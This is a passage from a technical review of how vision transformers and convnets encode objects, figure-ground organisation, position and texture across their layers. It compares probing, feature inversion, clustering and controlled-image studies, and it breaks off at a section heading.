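The comparison covered a supervised ViT, DINOv2, iGPT (a transformer trained to predict an image pixel by pixel) and ConvNeXt, a 2022 convnet trained on class labels. Layers generally matched best with layers at the same relative depth in the other models. The exception was iGPT, whose layers all had similar neighbourhoods, closest to those in the early layers of the other models.

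To see what neighbouring images had in common, Mahaut and Baroni grouped images by edge density, colour warmth and texture roughness. They then measured what percentage of an image's ten nearest neighbours shared at least one of its groups, which would be 15.2% by chance. In early layers, the figure was above 48% for all four models. It fell considerably in the later layers of the two classifiers but stayed high in DINOv2 and iGPT. In DINOv2's late layers, neighbours also became increasingly similar in meaning, judged by whether people gave the images the same names. So a late layer can organise images by content and still retain low-level statistics. The two classifiers probably lose those statistics because their training objective doesn't require them.

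The loss fits the probe results for the supervised ViT, where boundaries and distance also became harder to decode in the later layers. But the statistics here describe whole images, and edge density includes the stripes on a rug as well as a dog's outline. DINOv2 was also more than three times the size of either classifier, which may have helped it keep both kinds of information.

ConvNeXt changed much less smoothly than the transformers. Its imbalance relative to a middle layer rose from about 0.2 at layer 5 to 0.3 at layer 6, then fell back below 0.2. Probes for single classes were also erratic. One for "pizza" reached 100% accuracy in an early layer, then fell to 50% for several layers before recovering. Some of these jumps may come from having very few test images, since ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class and the probes were tested on a tenth of the set. The irregular changes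 in imbalance are stronger evidence because they persisted with larger samples.

Mahaut and Baroni suggest that convolution is responsible, because each layer can combine only nearby features. The training objective also matters, since ConvNeXts trained without labels changed more smoothly from layer to layer than the supervised ones, though still less smoothly than the transformers.

### Rebuilding the image from a layer

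Feature inversion trains a second network to reconstruct the input image from a layer's vectors. This network minimises the squared pixel error, so it averages over the plausible images when the vectors don't determine a detail, and the missing detail appears as blur or a typical colour. An early feature inversion study found that AlexNet preserves colour and spatial information through all its layers.

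In *Understanding Transformer-based Vision Models through Inversion*, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) applied the method to ViT-B/16 and to DETR, an object detector that puts a transformer on top of a ResNet-50. They trained a separate inverse for each main component and chained the inverses to reconstruct the image.

Reconstructions from DETR's ResNet were slightly blurred but kept the scene layout and the objects' rough shapes. After its transformer encoder, colours shifted towards typical ones, and after the decoder, shapes changed as well. The reconstruction added a suit to a man with a tie, and small objects that DETR didn't detect disappeared. Reconstructions from the ViT's final patch tokens still showed the original shapes, colours and arrangement. This shows only that the information survives in some form, since raw pixels would also allow a perfect reconstruction without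 marking any object boundaries.

When Rathjens and colleagues recoloured a bus blue, it stayed blue in the ViT reconstructions, but DETR's decoder restored it to a typical red. Recolouring whole images reduced the ViT's accuracy but barely affected DETR's.

They also replaced 20% of the tokens with noise before the encoder. In the ViT, the noise was still confined to the corresponding patches at the end, while DETR replaced it with plausible content. The ViT result agrees with the CKA finding that a standard ViT's final tokens remain tied to their own patches. But the experiment isn't a clean comparison of convnets and transformers, because DETR contains both and was trained on different data with a different objective.

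Because the ViT's tokens are local, Rathjens and colleagues asked how much its patches need to exchange information. They disabled attention between patches, so that only the CLS token could gather information from them, and fine-tuned the model on ImageNet. Its accuracy was about 69%, compared with 76% for the normal ViT-B/16. In the altered model, a patch token depends only on its own 256 pixels, so it can't record which other patches belong to the same object. Most of the ViT's accuracy on ImageNet evidently doesn't require object binding in the patch tokens.

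## Grouping patches without labels: object regions and position artefacts

Clustering can show which patches within a picture resemble one another, which whole-layer comparison can't do because it gives each photograph a single row. An algorithm groups patch vectors by similarity alone, and the researcher then checks whether the groups match labelled objects. Because the algorithm never uses the labels, a good match depends less on the test itself than a good probe score does. However, clustering groups patches by whatever varies most between them, which in some transformers is their position in the image.

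### k-means over patches from many images

k-means summarises a large set of vectors by a few typical ones, called centroids. Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding*, apply it to one layer of a frozen ViT:

1. Run a batch of images through the network and collect the vector of every patch.
2. Choose the starting centroids. They use the 27 main directions of variation in a sample of patches, because their data set has 27 classes.
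3. Assign each patch to the centroid with which it has the highest cosine similarity.
4. Move each centroid towards the patches assigned to it.
5. Repeat with new batches, here 5,000 times with 24 images each.
6. Pair each cluster with a different class, so that clusters and labelled regions agree as well as possible over the whole test set.

The score is the mean intersection over union (IoU) of the paired clusters and classes. The labels are used only in the last step, after clustering.

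### Spectral clustering of one image

Spectral clustering starts from the similarity of every pair of patches in one image. The patches form a graph, in which the link between patches $i$ and $j$ has weight $A_{ij}$, and the method looks for a way to cut the graph that breaks only weak links. Take four patches from the living-room photograph: the dog's head, its hindquarters and two pieces of sofa. Suppose their similarities are

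$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.8 & 1 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row adds up to 2, the patch's degree. A matrix $D$ holds the degrees on its diagonal, and the method solves

$$(D - A)\,\mathbf{x} = \lambda D\,\mathbf{x}.$$

The solution with the smallest $\lambda$ is always $\mathbf{x} = (1, 1, 1, 1)$, with $\lambda = 0$. It gives every patch the same value, so it doesn't divide the image. The next solution is $\mathbf{x} = (1, 1, -1, -1)$. For the dog's head, the left side of the equation is 2 − (1 + 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 0.4 and the right side is $2\lambda$, so $\lambda = 0.2$. The signs put the two dog patches in one group and the two sofa patches in the other. The two remaining solutions have $\lambda = 0.9$.

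In this example, $\lambda$ exactly equals the normalized value of the cut. Separating the dog from the sofa breaks four links of 0.1, or 0.4 in total. The degrees on each side add up to 4, so dividing the broken weight by each side's total gives 0.4/4 + 0.4/4 = 0.2. Cutting off the head alone would break 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.0 and give 1.0/2 + 1.0/6, or about 0.67. Dividing by the degrees keeps the method from just cutting off single patches. In a real image with 196 patches, the solutions take many values between the extremes and only approximate the best cut. To get more than two regions, the researcher keeps several solutions and runs k-means on the values they give each patch.

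K-means over many images tests for categories that hold across images, because a patch on a Labrador and a patch on a spaniel in another photograph fall into the same cluster only if both lie near the same centroid. Spectral clustering builds a new graph for each image, so region 1 in one picture has no connection with region 1 in the next. If a network represented each dog differently from its background but also differently from every other dog, spectral clustering would find each dog's outline, but k-means would find no "dog" cluster. Neither method fully tests object binding, since two brown dogs lying side by side might form one group under either, and neither shows which region is the figure.

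### Regions in CLIP, DINO and MAE

*Deciphering 'What' and 'Where' Visual Pathways from Spectral Clustering* (Zhang, Yunis and Maire, 2023) used the spectral method without choosing a layer in advance. It built a graph from the query-key products of every attention head in every layer and searched for one set of patch values that suited all the graphs on average. It then used k-means to divide each image into 2 to 10 regions. The table compares this with plain k-means on each image's final features, using mean IoU on PASCAL VOC.

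| Model | k-means, final features | Spectral, all attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| CLIP | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| MAE | 0.48 | 0.74 |

The models differ by up to 0.26 on their final features but by only 0.04 when all layers contribute. All three seem to compute object regions somewhere in their layers, but only DINO's final features can be divided well by simple clustering. The two columns differ in both the method and the layers used, so they don't show how much each contributes. The scoring is also lenient, because each region is given whichever true label it overlaps most. A score of 0.78 therefore measures how well the regions follow the labelled outlines, and a model could reach it without recognising what is inside them.

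### Object-shaped attention in DINO

Interest in label-free segmentation grew after *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO and showed maps of its CLS token's attention in the last layer. The maps often had the shape of the main object. To make a mask, a researcher averages the maps over heads and keeps the patches whose average attention is above a threshold.

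Caron and colleagues claimed that information about segmentation emerges less clearly in supervised ViTs and convnets. Later accounts made the claim stronger; for example, *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (2024), a survey, says that segmentation does not appear explicitly in either. However, when Walmer and colleagues scored attention masks, MoCo, MAE and BEiT did about as well as DINO, and the supervised ViT and CLIP fell far behind mainly in late layers. Much of the original contrast therefore depends on looking only at the end of the network.

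*Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) criticizes the early analysis of DINO as often qualitative. *ViTAMINS* (2026) examines whether object-shaped attention is specific to DINO's training method. All the methods it compared separated foreground from background, but this evidence again consists of example pictures.

In *Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors*, Amir, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021) described the content of each patch by its key, one of the vectors used to compute attention maps, rather than by the maps themselves. In DINO's last layer, keys from 50 photographs of animals grouped mainly by body part, so one species' legs lay near another's. Keys from a supervised ViT with the same architecture and training images grouped mainly by species, regardless of body part. DINO's early layers grouped patches mostly by location,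 its middle layers by both location and content, and its late layers mostly by content.

They tested the keys on 40 sets of six photographs, each showing related things such as cars, buses and trains. k-means pooled the patches of all six images, and the CLS token's attention determined which clusters counted as foreground. The masks overlapped the labelled objects by 79.5%, compared with 72.7% for queries, 69.2% for tokens and 49.2% for values. Amir and colleagues also made masks without clustering, by thresholding attention in the ViTs and features in the ResNets:

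| Training | ViT | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 75.0 | 37.7 |
| Class labels | 39.9 | 40.0 |

Only the transformer trained with DINO scored well. The comparison between architectures is rough because a ResNet has no attention maps to threshold and its last feature grid is much coarser.

### Segmentation from class labels in CRATE

Yu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers*, kept the class labels and changed the architecture. Their network, CRATE, resembles a ViT with two changes. Each attention head uses a single learned map for queries, keys and values instead of three separate ones, and each block replaces the MLP with a step that rewrites a token as a sparse combination of learned directions. Both changes come from a mathematical objective that favours compact groups of similar tokens.

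They turned the CLS token's attention into masks, using the best head of each model, and measured mean IoU on PASCAL VOC.

| Model | Training | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Class labels | 14.1 | 19.2 |
| CRATE | Class labels | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| ViT | DINO | 27.0 | 27.3 |

CRATE comes much closer to DINO than the ordinary supervised ViT does, so a network trained with labels can also develop object-shaped attention in its late layers. CRATE's lead over the supervised ViT shrinks from 9.8 points in the small models to 4.4 in the base models, and two sizes are too few to tell whether it would persist in larger ones.

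Swapping in one component at a time showed that the attention step mattered most for these masks. A small ViT with CRATE's attention and an ordinary MLP scored 22.0, while one with ordinary attention and CRATE's sparse step scored 18.4. A harder test used a spectral method to separate individual objects in COCO photographs. Both hybrids scored almost zero on it, and only the full CRATE network did noticeably better, with an average precision of about 1%, compared with nearly 2% for DINO.

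Yu, Chu and colleagues describe CRATE as the first supervised vision model with emergent segmentation. At most, this is true only for this kind of attention map. The supervised ViT's earlier layers segment objects better than its last ones, and probes recover object masks from a ResNet trained on class labels.

### Ten models at every layer

The studies so far mostly compare one or two models at one or two layers. Yu, Franzen and colleagues ran k-means across images on ten models: a supervised ViT, CLIP, MAE, MoCo-v3, DINO, DINOv2 with and without registers, DINOv3, Mugs and iBOT. Mugs learns to match views at several levels of detail, while iBOT, DINOv2 and DINOv3 combine DINO's method with restoring masked patches. For each model, they clustered keys, queries, values and tokens separately at every layer, which makes 480 clusterings for the base-sized models alone.

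The 27 classes come from COCO-Stuff, which labels background such as sky, floor and ceiling as well as objects. Yu, Franzen and colleagues chose it because its classes depend less on position than those of similar data sets. They also repeated part of the study on street scenes and animals.

The best segmentation usually came from an intermediate layer. Tokens were the best of the four vector types in nearly every model. This contradicts the preference for keys that Amir and colleagues established and that the 2024 survey repeats as a general rule. A second test, matching keypoints between different objects of the same category, suggests why. The table gives the percentage of correct matches for base-sized models, with each vector type measured at its best layer. The last column gives the layer where the model's best vector type scores highest.

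| Model | Keys | Queries | Values | Tokens | Best layer of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 27.6 | 27.8 | 27.4 | 31.0 | 9 |
| CLIP | 33.1 | 32.3 | 34.5 | 35.6 | 8 |
| MAE | 26.6 | 27.7 | 32.2 | 19.5 | 12 |
| MoCo-v3 | 31.9 | 28.8 | 30.1 | 34.2 | 10 |
| Mugs | 36.6 | 34.8 | 34.0 | 38.6 | 10 |
| DINO | 34.9 | 32.6 | 32.5 | 35.5 | 9 |
| iBOT | 34.5 | 33.8 | 41.0 | 43.5 | 12 |
| DINOv2 | 44.6 | 43.0 | 56.9 | 57.3 | 11 |
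| DINOv2 with registers | 45.1 | 43.9 | 53.3 | 56.5 | 10 |
| DINOv3 | 39.2 | 39.7 | 57.3 | 57.9 | 11 |

Keys and tokens are less than a point apart in DINO, the model that Amir and colleagues studied, but almost 19 points apart in DINOv3. Using keys was reasonable for DINO, but it had become a rule for transformers without much testing on other models. Some of the disagreement also comes from the task. Earlier pipelines that favoured DINO's keys segmented one image at a time, and a vector type that works well for outlines may not be the best for categories shared across images.

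The supervised ViT and CLIP lost the most after their best layer. In three example image pairs, a point on one object matched large parts of the other photograph in the final layer, including irrelevant background, while DINOv3's final tokens still matched the corresponding part. Yu, Franzen and colleagues suggest that training on whole-image labels or captions makes late tokens summarise the image at the expense of local detail. They haven't tested that explanation, but Walmer and colleagues found the same peaks at layers 9 and 8, and Sanghavi's probes also became worse at recovering boundaries and distance towards the end of a supervised ViT.

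Larger models often scored worse on segmentation, although they all improved at matching points. One reason may be that they group patches differently. With 97 clusters, the base version of DINOv2 with registers separated cats from bears and horses, while the large version put the faces of several species into one cluster. Grouping faces across species is no less meaningful, but it scores badly against labels for whole objects.

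### Measuring the positional effect

Many of the clusters followed neither objects nor parts. Patches from the bottom-left corner of MAE's images, for instance, fell into the same cluster whatever the pictures showed. Yu, Franzen and colleagues call this the positional effect and measure it by mutual information, the amount that a patch's position reveals about its cluster:

$$I = \sum_{p}\sum_{k} s_{pk}\,\ln\frac{s_{pk}}{s_p\, s_k} .$$

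Here $s_{pk}$ is the share of all pixels in the data set that lie at position $p$ and belong to cluster $k$, $s_p$ is the share at position $p$, and $s_k$ is the share in cluster $k$. Dividing by the entropy of the clusters, which measures how evenly pixels spread over them, puts the result between 0 and 1.

Suppose there are two positions, top and bottom, and two equally large clusters. If cluster A covers 80% of the top and 20% of the bottom, the shares of patches in the four combinations of position and cluster are 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The mutual information is 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.25), or about 0.19, and dividing by ln 2 gives 0.28. The result would be 1 if A covered the top half of every image, and 0 if it covered half of the top and half of the bottom.

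The true labels don't score 0 either, since sky is usually at the top and people are often near the centre, so only the amount by which a model's score exceeds theirs is informative. The keys of every model in the main comparison scored higher than the labels, and the gap was largest in models trained to restore masked patches. DINO's keys clustered by position in layers 2 and 3 and progressively less in later layers. In MAE, clustering by position became strong around layer 5, and in DINOv3 it was strong in the keys of every layer. Tokens generally clustered by position much less than keys did, except in DINOv3, where the effect rose sharply in the last layers.

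Amir and colleagues' finding that position fades with layer depth is therefore another result about DINO that doesn't apply to all transformers.

Across all models, layers and vector types, the positional effect correlated with segmentation quality at −0.59. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a cluster that follows position more closely than the labels do must disagree with the labels somewhere, which lowers its score. Neighbouring layers of one model also aren't independent observations. The correlation still indicates that position is a common source of segmentation errors across very different models.

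The positional effect differs from locality bias, which is a preference for nearby patches. A head that always attends to the patch above has a strong locality bias but need not encode absolute position. The positional effect and locality bias were correlated at 0.70 in keys and queries. Yu, Franzen and colleagues argue that position in the keys and queries causes the locality bias, since attention is computed from their products. Position could be a cause, but keys and queries contain both position and content, and the correlation doesn't separate their effects.

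### False ceilings and floors

The large version of DINOv3 produced one cluster along the top of its images and another along the bottom. The final matching step, which has to give every cluster a class, named the first "ceiling" and the second "floor", in outdoor photographs as well as indoor ones. It named a third cluster, which followed parts of the left and right edges, "solid". DINOv3 itself has no such categories. The top cluster was matched to "ceiling" because a cluster that covers the top edge overlaps ceilings more than most other things.

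The bands in this map come from position in the frame, but in a photograph of an empty room they would line up with the ceiling, walls and floor, and a reader could easily conclude that the network represents the room's layout. Over a close-up of a dog, the same bands would not match the contents of the image. A map that resembles scene layout is therefore weak evidence of layout until the researcher has checked images in which position and layout disagree. One test would be to crop a photograph so that the floor reaches the top edge, since a cluster for floors should move with the floor.

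Yu, Franzen and colleagues suspect that these clusters explain why DINOv3-Large segments worse than DINOv3-Base, whose false regions appear only near the bottom. They acknowledge that the larger model's clusters may also fit the 27 classes less well for other reasons. The larger model's tokens matched points between objects slightly better than the base model's (60.3% against 57.9%), so position information hasn't replaced local detail.

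The result also affects how to interpret the evidence on scene distance in DINOv3. When Wang and colleagues fitted a separate regression to each image, distance became easier to predict towards the last layer of the large model. Indoors, position alone predicts distance fairly well, so a growing position signal would improve such a regression even if the layers gained no information about distance. That signal wouldn't explain their other analysis, which compared averages over whole images.

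### Reading position from noise

In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) checked for position information with a linear probe, which doesn't depend on how k-means divides the patches. They used microscope images of materials, which have no natural top or bottom, and images of pure noise. For each image, they fitted a regression on about 2.5% of the output patches to predict their horizontal and vertical positions, then tested it on the rest. $R^2$ is the share of variation in position that the probe explains. It is 1 for perfect prediction and falls below 0 when the probe does worse than a constant guess.

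| Model | Microscope images | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-B | 0.07 | −0.05 |
| CLIP-B | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| DINO-B | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| DINOv2-B | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| MAE-B | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| DINOv3-S+ | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Noise contains no scene, so the high values must come from position. DINO has a fairly high value even though its late keys and tokens cluster mostly by content. These results are compatible, because a probe can detect a small position signal even when larger differences determine the k-means clusters. SAM, which started as an MAE and was then trained on labelled masks, scored 0.77 on the microscope images. Training on labels therefore doesn't necessarily remove position information, and a task that requires a prediction at every pixel may preserve it.

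DINOv3's result is surprising because its designers chose its position encoding partly to keep absolute position out of the features. DINO and DINOv2 add a position vector to each patch once, at the start. DINOv3 instead rotates the queries and keys in every layer by angles that depend on location, so position affects their product only through the distance and direction between two patches. In a one-layer toy model, however, Pawlowsky and colleagues found that attention with these rotations could learn to output a patch's coordinates from random input. Applying the rotations again at each layer may explain why DINOv3's features contain more position information in deeper layers.

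They then retrained DINOv2 with a different scheme, which only reduces attention between distant patches and treats opposite edges of the image as neighbours. The small model's $R^2$ on microscope images fell from 0.86 to −0.06, while probes for object classes on ordinary photographs did about as well as before. Most of the position signal is evidently unnecessary for those classes, though it may help with large objects. When the researchers enlarged a photograph of a dog, the original model's features stayed similar across the patches of the dog's head, but the retrained model's features followed local colour and texture more.

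### Separating position from content

Retraining changes the model. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers*, separate position from content by averaging, without altering any weights. They write the token at position $p$ for image $x$ as

$$\mathbf{f}^{(p)}(x) = \boldsymbol{\mu}_1 + \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{p}}^{(p)} + \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{c}}^{(p)}(x).$$

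The first term is the average over all images and positions. The second is the average at position $p$ minus that overall average, and the third is whatever remains in this particular image. Suppose each token were a single number, and image A had 6 at the top and 2 at the bottom, while image B had 8 and 4. The overall average is 5, the position terms are +2 and −2, and the remainders are −1 for both patches of A and +1 for both patches of B.

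Doshi and colleagues applied this method to 5,000 ImageNet photographs in a supervised ViT-B/16 and a base-sized DINOv2 with registers. In the early layers of both models, a linear probe could identify a patch's exact position almost perfectly. Accuracy stayed high for longer in DINOv2, through about layer 8, but fell to roughly 20% in both models by the final layer. After the subtraction, the probes did no better than chance, which confirms that it removes linearly decodable position information.

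The position terms also differed in shape between the models. In DINOv2 they formed a flat sheet at every layer, with neighbouring patches next to each other, as in the image. In the supervised ViT they had collapsed almost to a line by layer 5, so patches from different places could lie close together. The remainder changed more between early and late layers in DINOv2 than in the supervised ViT. Doshi and colleagues believe that keeping a map of the image while updating its content lets DINOv2 process whole shapes better. But the two models they compare also differ in patch size and training data, and they don't test whether destroying the sheet impairs shape processing.

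The names "position" and "content" are also slightly misleading, because the first term captures what is constant at a location across the data set and the second captures what varies. If the top of most photographs is sky, the average token there contains some sky, and the method counts it as position. Still, a doubtful cluster can be checked by subtracting the position term from every token and running k-means again. A "ceiling" cluster produced by position should vanish or shrink, while one that tracks real ceilings should largely survive.

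### Layout and identity in a generative model

A clearer division appears in Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text by removing noise step by step. Zhang and colleagues extended their graphs across images and built two versions. One uses the similarity of queries to keys, which controls where attention goes, and they call it a "where" pathway. The other uses the similarity of values, which are what attention passes on, and they call it a "what" pathway.

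| Test | Query-key graph | Value graph |
|---|---|---|
| 27 COCO-Stuff classes (mean IoU, %) | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| Predicting position in the frame (error) | 19.5 | 43.1 |
| Classes split into left and right (mean IoU, %) | 10.1 | 5.1 |

The value graph is about twice as good for categories, and the query-key graph is better for both spatial tests. Zhang and colleagues describe the query-key results as scene layout because the main groups in varied photographs looked like ground, subject, background and sky. Their measurements don't separate layout from position in the frame. Predicting coordinates tests position directly. A feature that combined "car" with "left of the frame" would pass the last test without encoding the car's position relative to anything else.

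The division only partly carries over to networks that recognise images. Keys and queries in MAE and DINOv3 also contain a lot of positional information, and their values are better for matching object parts. But in DINO, keys from late layers group body parts across species and match points slightly better than values do, so its keys also contain a lot of information about what is in the image.

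## Controlled images: which cues separate figure from ground and bind patches into objects

In an ordinary photograph, the cues that distinguish an object from its background occur together. A dog in a living room, for example, has fur, is near the centre of the image, takes up less space than the room and has a closed outline surrounded by other things. A probe that labels the dog's patches correctly could rely on any of these cues.

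To separate the cues, researchers train a probe on photographs and then test it, without retraining, on images in which they have removed or isolated one cue. If accuracy stays the same after they remove a cue, the probe doesn't depend on it. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the probe may depend on the cue or may just perform poorly on unfamiliar images.

### Figure and ground in 25 transformers

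*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) applies this method to 25 frozen ViTs. The photographs come from the MSRA-10K data set, where each picture has one dominant object and a mask of it. At every layer, a linear probe predicted whether a patch token belonged to the figure or the ground. The researchers left out patches that overlapped both and used a separate set of photographs to choose each model's best layer.

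They compared the probes with three kinds of baseline. The *spatial prior* uses only how often each position belonged to the figure in the training photographs. *Random features* are the tokens of the same networks with random weights. The *region rules* are given the true outlines and only select which region is the figure, by its area, its overlap with the image centre or the distance of its midpoint from the centre.

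The table gives the percentage of patches that each probe or baseline labelled correctly, for nine of the models. All the probes learned only from photographs. "B" and "L" stand for base and large.

| | Photographs | New textures | Surroundedness | Convexity | Parallelism | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT-3-L | 98.1 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 73.0 | 63.5 | 50.1 |
| DINOv3-L | 97.4 | 96.7 | 96.8 | 64.0 | 59.2 | 53.2 |
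| CLIP-L | 97.0 | 96.6 | 96.1 | 68.5 | 59.2 | 52.8 |
| MAE-B | 97.9 | 95.9 | 95.0 | 64.4 | 52.6 | 50.5 |
| DINOv2-L | 96.8 | 95.8 | 96.1 | 67.7 | 65.2 | 55.2 |
| MAE-L | 98.1 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 62.2 | 52.5 | 50.2 |
| DeiT III-L | 98.2 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 61.8 | 53.5 | 51.1 |
| AugReg-L | 97.1 | 90.9 | 86.7 | 62.6 | 53.2 | 50.5 |
| FlexiViT-B | 95.8 | 85.8 | 78.7 | 55.5 | 49.8 | 50.4 |
| Spatial prior | 79.8 | 79.8 | 72.1 | 53.1 | 49.6 | 50.1 |
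| Area rule | 92.4 | 94.4 | 66.0 | 54.8 | 62.7 | 52.3 |
| Centre-overlap rule | 74.6 | 71.5 | 53.5 | 55.0 | 58.1 | 50.6 |
| Midpoint rule | 92.2 | 90.1 | 59.8 | 50.6 | 62.7 | 52.3 |

DeiT III, AugReg and FlexiViT are supervised ViTs with different training recipes. BEiT-3 learned from masked images and text, and then from ImageNet labels.

On photographs, all 25 models scored between 95.8% and 98.2%, and random features did much worse. Training therefore puts figure-ground information into the tokens. But the spatial prior alone reaches 79.8%, because photographers tend to centre their subject. This test can't show which cues produce the remaining accuracy.

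### Replacing the textures

The "new textures" test kept the outlines of the test photographs but filled the figure and the ground with random textures or plain colours. It also swapped the two fillings, which would reverse the labels from a probe that simply marked anything furry as figure. In further versions, a straight line divided the figure into two different textures, so that no single filling marked out the whole object.

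BEiT-3-L did slightly better on these images than on the photographs, and several other models lost only a point or two. The supervised models generally lost more. AugReg-L fell by about 6 points and FlexiViT-B by 10, but DeiT III-L fell by less than 4, so training on labels doesn't always make figure-ground information depend on familiar textures. The weaker models did poorly mainly on plain colours. A flat red region looks very unlike a photograph, so their low scores may partly reflect unfamiliar input.

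The test shows that most probes don't need familiar textures, but it doesn't quite show that they use shape. The two regions are still easy to tell apart with new fillings, so a model could find them by texture and then choose one by area. The area rule, which chooses by area using perfect outlines, scores 94.4%, higher than nine of the 25 models. The evidence for shape comes more from the synthetic images.

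### Surroundedness, convexity, parallelism and symmetry

Gestalt psychology, a school of research on perception from the early twentieth century, described properties of a region that make people see it as the figure. The study tested four of them on synthetic images with random textures and colours:

- *Surroundedness.* A random shape has background on every side. It covers either 8–25% of the image and avoids the centre, or 50–60%, so rules based on size or centring do poorly.
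- *Convexity.* A parabola divides the image in two, and the region that bulges outward counts as the figure. It may be the smaller or the larger region.
- *Parallelism.* A winding stripe of constant width counts as the figure.
- *Symmetry.* Curved edges divide the image into vertical columns, and the ones with mirror-symmetric sides count as the figure.

All 25 models beat every baseline on surroundedness, and 17 scored above 93%. The shapes are random and often off-centre, so the probes can't rely on recognisable objects or the usual position of a photograph's subject. This is the strongest evidence in the study that figure-ground information depends on shape.

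The preference for convex regions was much weaker. The best score was 73.0%, compared with about 50% for guessing, though every model did slightly better than the baselines. For parallelism, only DINOv2-L and BEiT-3-L beat the area rule. The models showed no clear preference for symmetry, and the best of the 25 scored 56.7%.

The tokens can contain information about a cue even when a probe scores low on it. When the researchers trained new probes directly on the synthetic images, BEiT-3-L's scores rose from 73.0% to 97.7% on convexity, from 63.5% to 91.8% on parallelism and from 50.1% to 80.2% on symmetry. The researchers infer that the networks link these cues less strongly to figure-ground organisation than they link surroundedness. The training photographs may also contribute to the low scores. If nearly every object in them is surrounded, training on them may do little to make a probe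 give weight to convexity, even if the network represents it well.

Large models did significantly better than base models in every test except convexity and symmetry. The effect of the training objective is harder to judge. Models trained to restore masked patches generally did better than those trained for object recognition, but the masked group includes BEiT and BEiT-3, and the tested versions of both were also trained on ImageNet labels. The top model's results are therefore weak evidence of what masking does by itself.

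### Probes that work for the wrong reason

Figure-ground information rose over the first few layers and usually peaked around the middle of the network. In some models it then declined, much as boundary information does in Sanghavi's probes of a supervised ViT.

Early-layer probes did reasonably well on photographs but fell to about chance on the controlled images. They had presumably learned low-level features that tend to accompany objects in photographs but not in the controlled images, such as sharp detail against a blurred background. By the middle layers, the probes could still identify the figure despite the change in texture.

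A random-weight baseline doesn't rule out this problem. Training can give an early layer better detectors for texture or blur, and a probe on that layer will then outscore the same probe on a random network, even though neither probe can locate the figure once those cues are removed. This could also explain the above-baseline mask scores of the early ResNet stages in Islam and colleagues' study.

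For convexity and parallelism, the best layer was sometimes later than the one chosen using photographs. The researchers suggest that a network resolves easy cases in its early layers and the harder synthetic ones in later layers. A peak in the middle layers therefore partly reflects how difficult the test images are.

### Texture and shape in class decisions

The shape result seems to conflict with the well-known claim in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues used style transfer to make images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and four convnets then assigned each image to one of 16 categories.

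Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. These percentages exclude the substantial fraction of images on which the answer matched neither.

ImageNet seems to be part of the cause. A version of ResNet-50 with receptive fields of at most 9 by 9 pixels still put the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, so local detail is often enough to classify them. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. On the repainted set, the 9-pixel network's accuracy was only 10.0%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images classified by shape 81% of the time in the conflict test, so the architecture doesn't prevent a network from using shape.

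Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the conflict test. The "texture" also included colour and pieces of local shape. The texture filled the background as well as the object, so it covered more area than the shape. People answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, rather than setting cues against each other, and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut each image into a grid and shuffled the squares, using a 3 by 3 grid to disrupt global shape and a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

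| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt | 93.8 | 60.6 | 91.0 | 96.1 |
| Supervised ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The older ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy on images with shuffled small squares, even though the texture inside each square was intact. A network that needed only texture should have lost much less. With modern training, the same architecture did about as well as the supervised ViT, so the training recipe matters at least as much here as the choice between convolution and attention.

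The comparison between columns is less reliable because the methods didn't weaken the cues equally. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling on the finer grid left only 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges between squares. The results show that convnets rely heavily on local shape, but texture probably matters more than these results suggest.

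Part of the disagreement is over the definition of texture. Geirhos and colleagues count a surface covered in repeated bottles as a texture, even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues would classify much of what Geirhos and colleagues call texture as local shape. Neither result is evidence that the older convnets relied on the whole object's outline as people do.

Neither contradicts the figure-ground results, because a class decision and a figure-ground probe measure different things. A network could mark the cat's whole outline as figure and still classify it as an elephant because of its elephant-skin texture. The figure-ground study also tested no convnets, so it can't show that transformers use shape where convnets don't.

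### Testing whether two patches share an object

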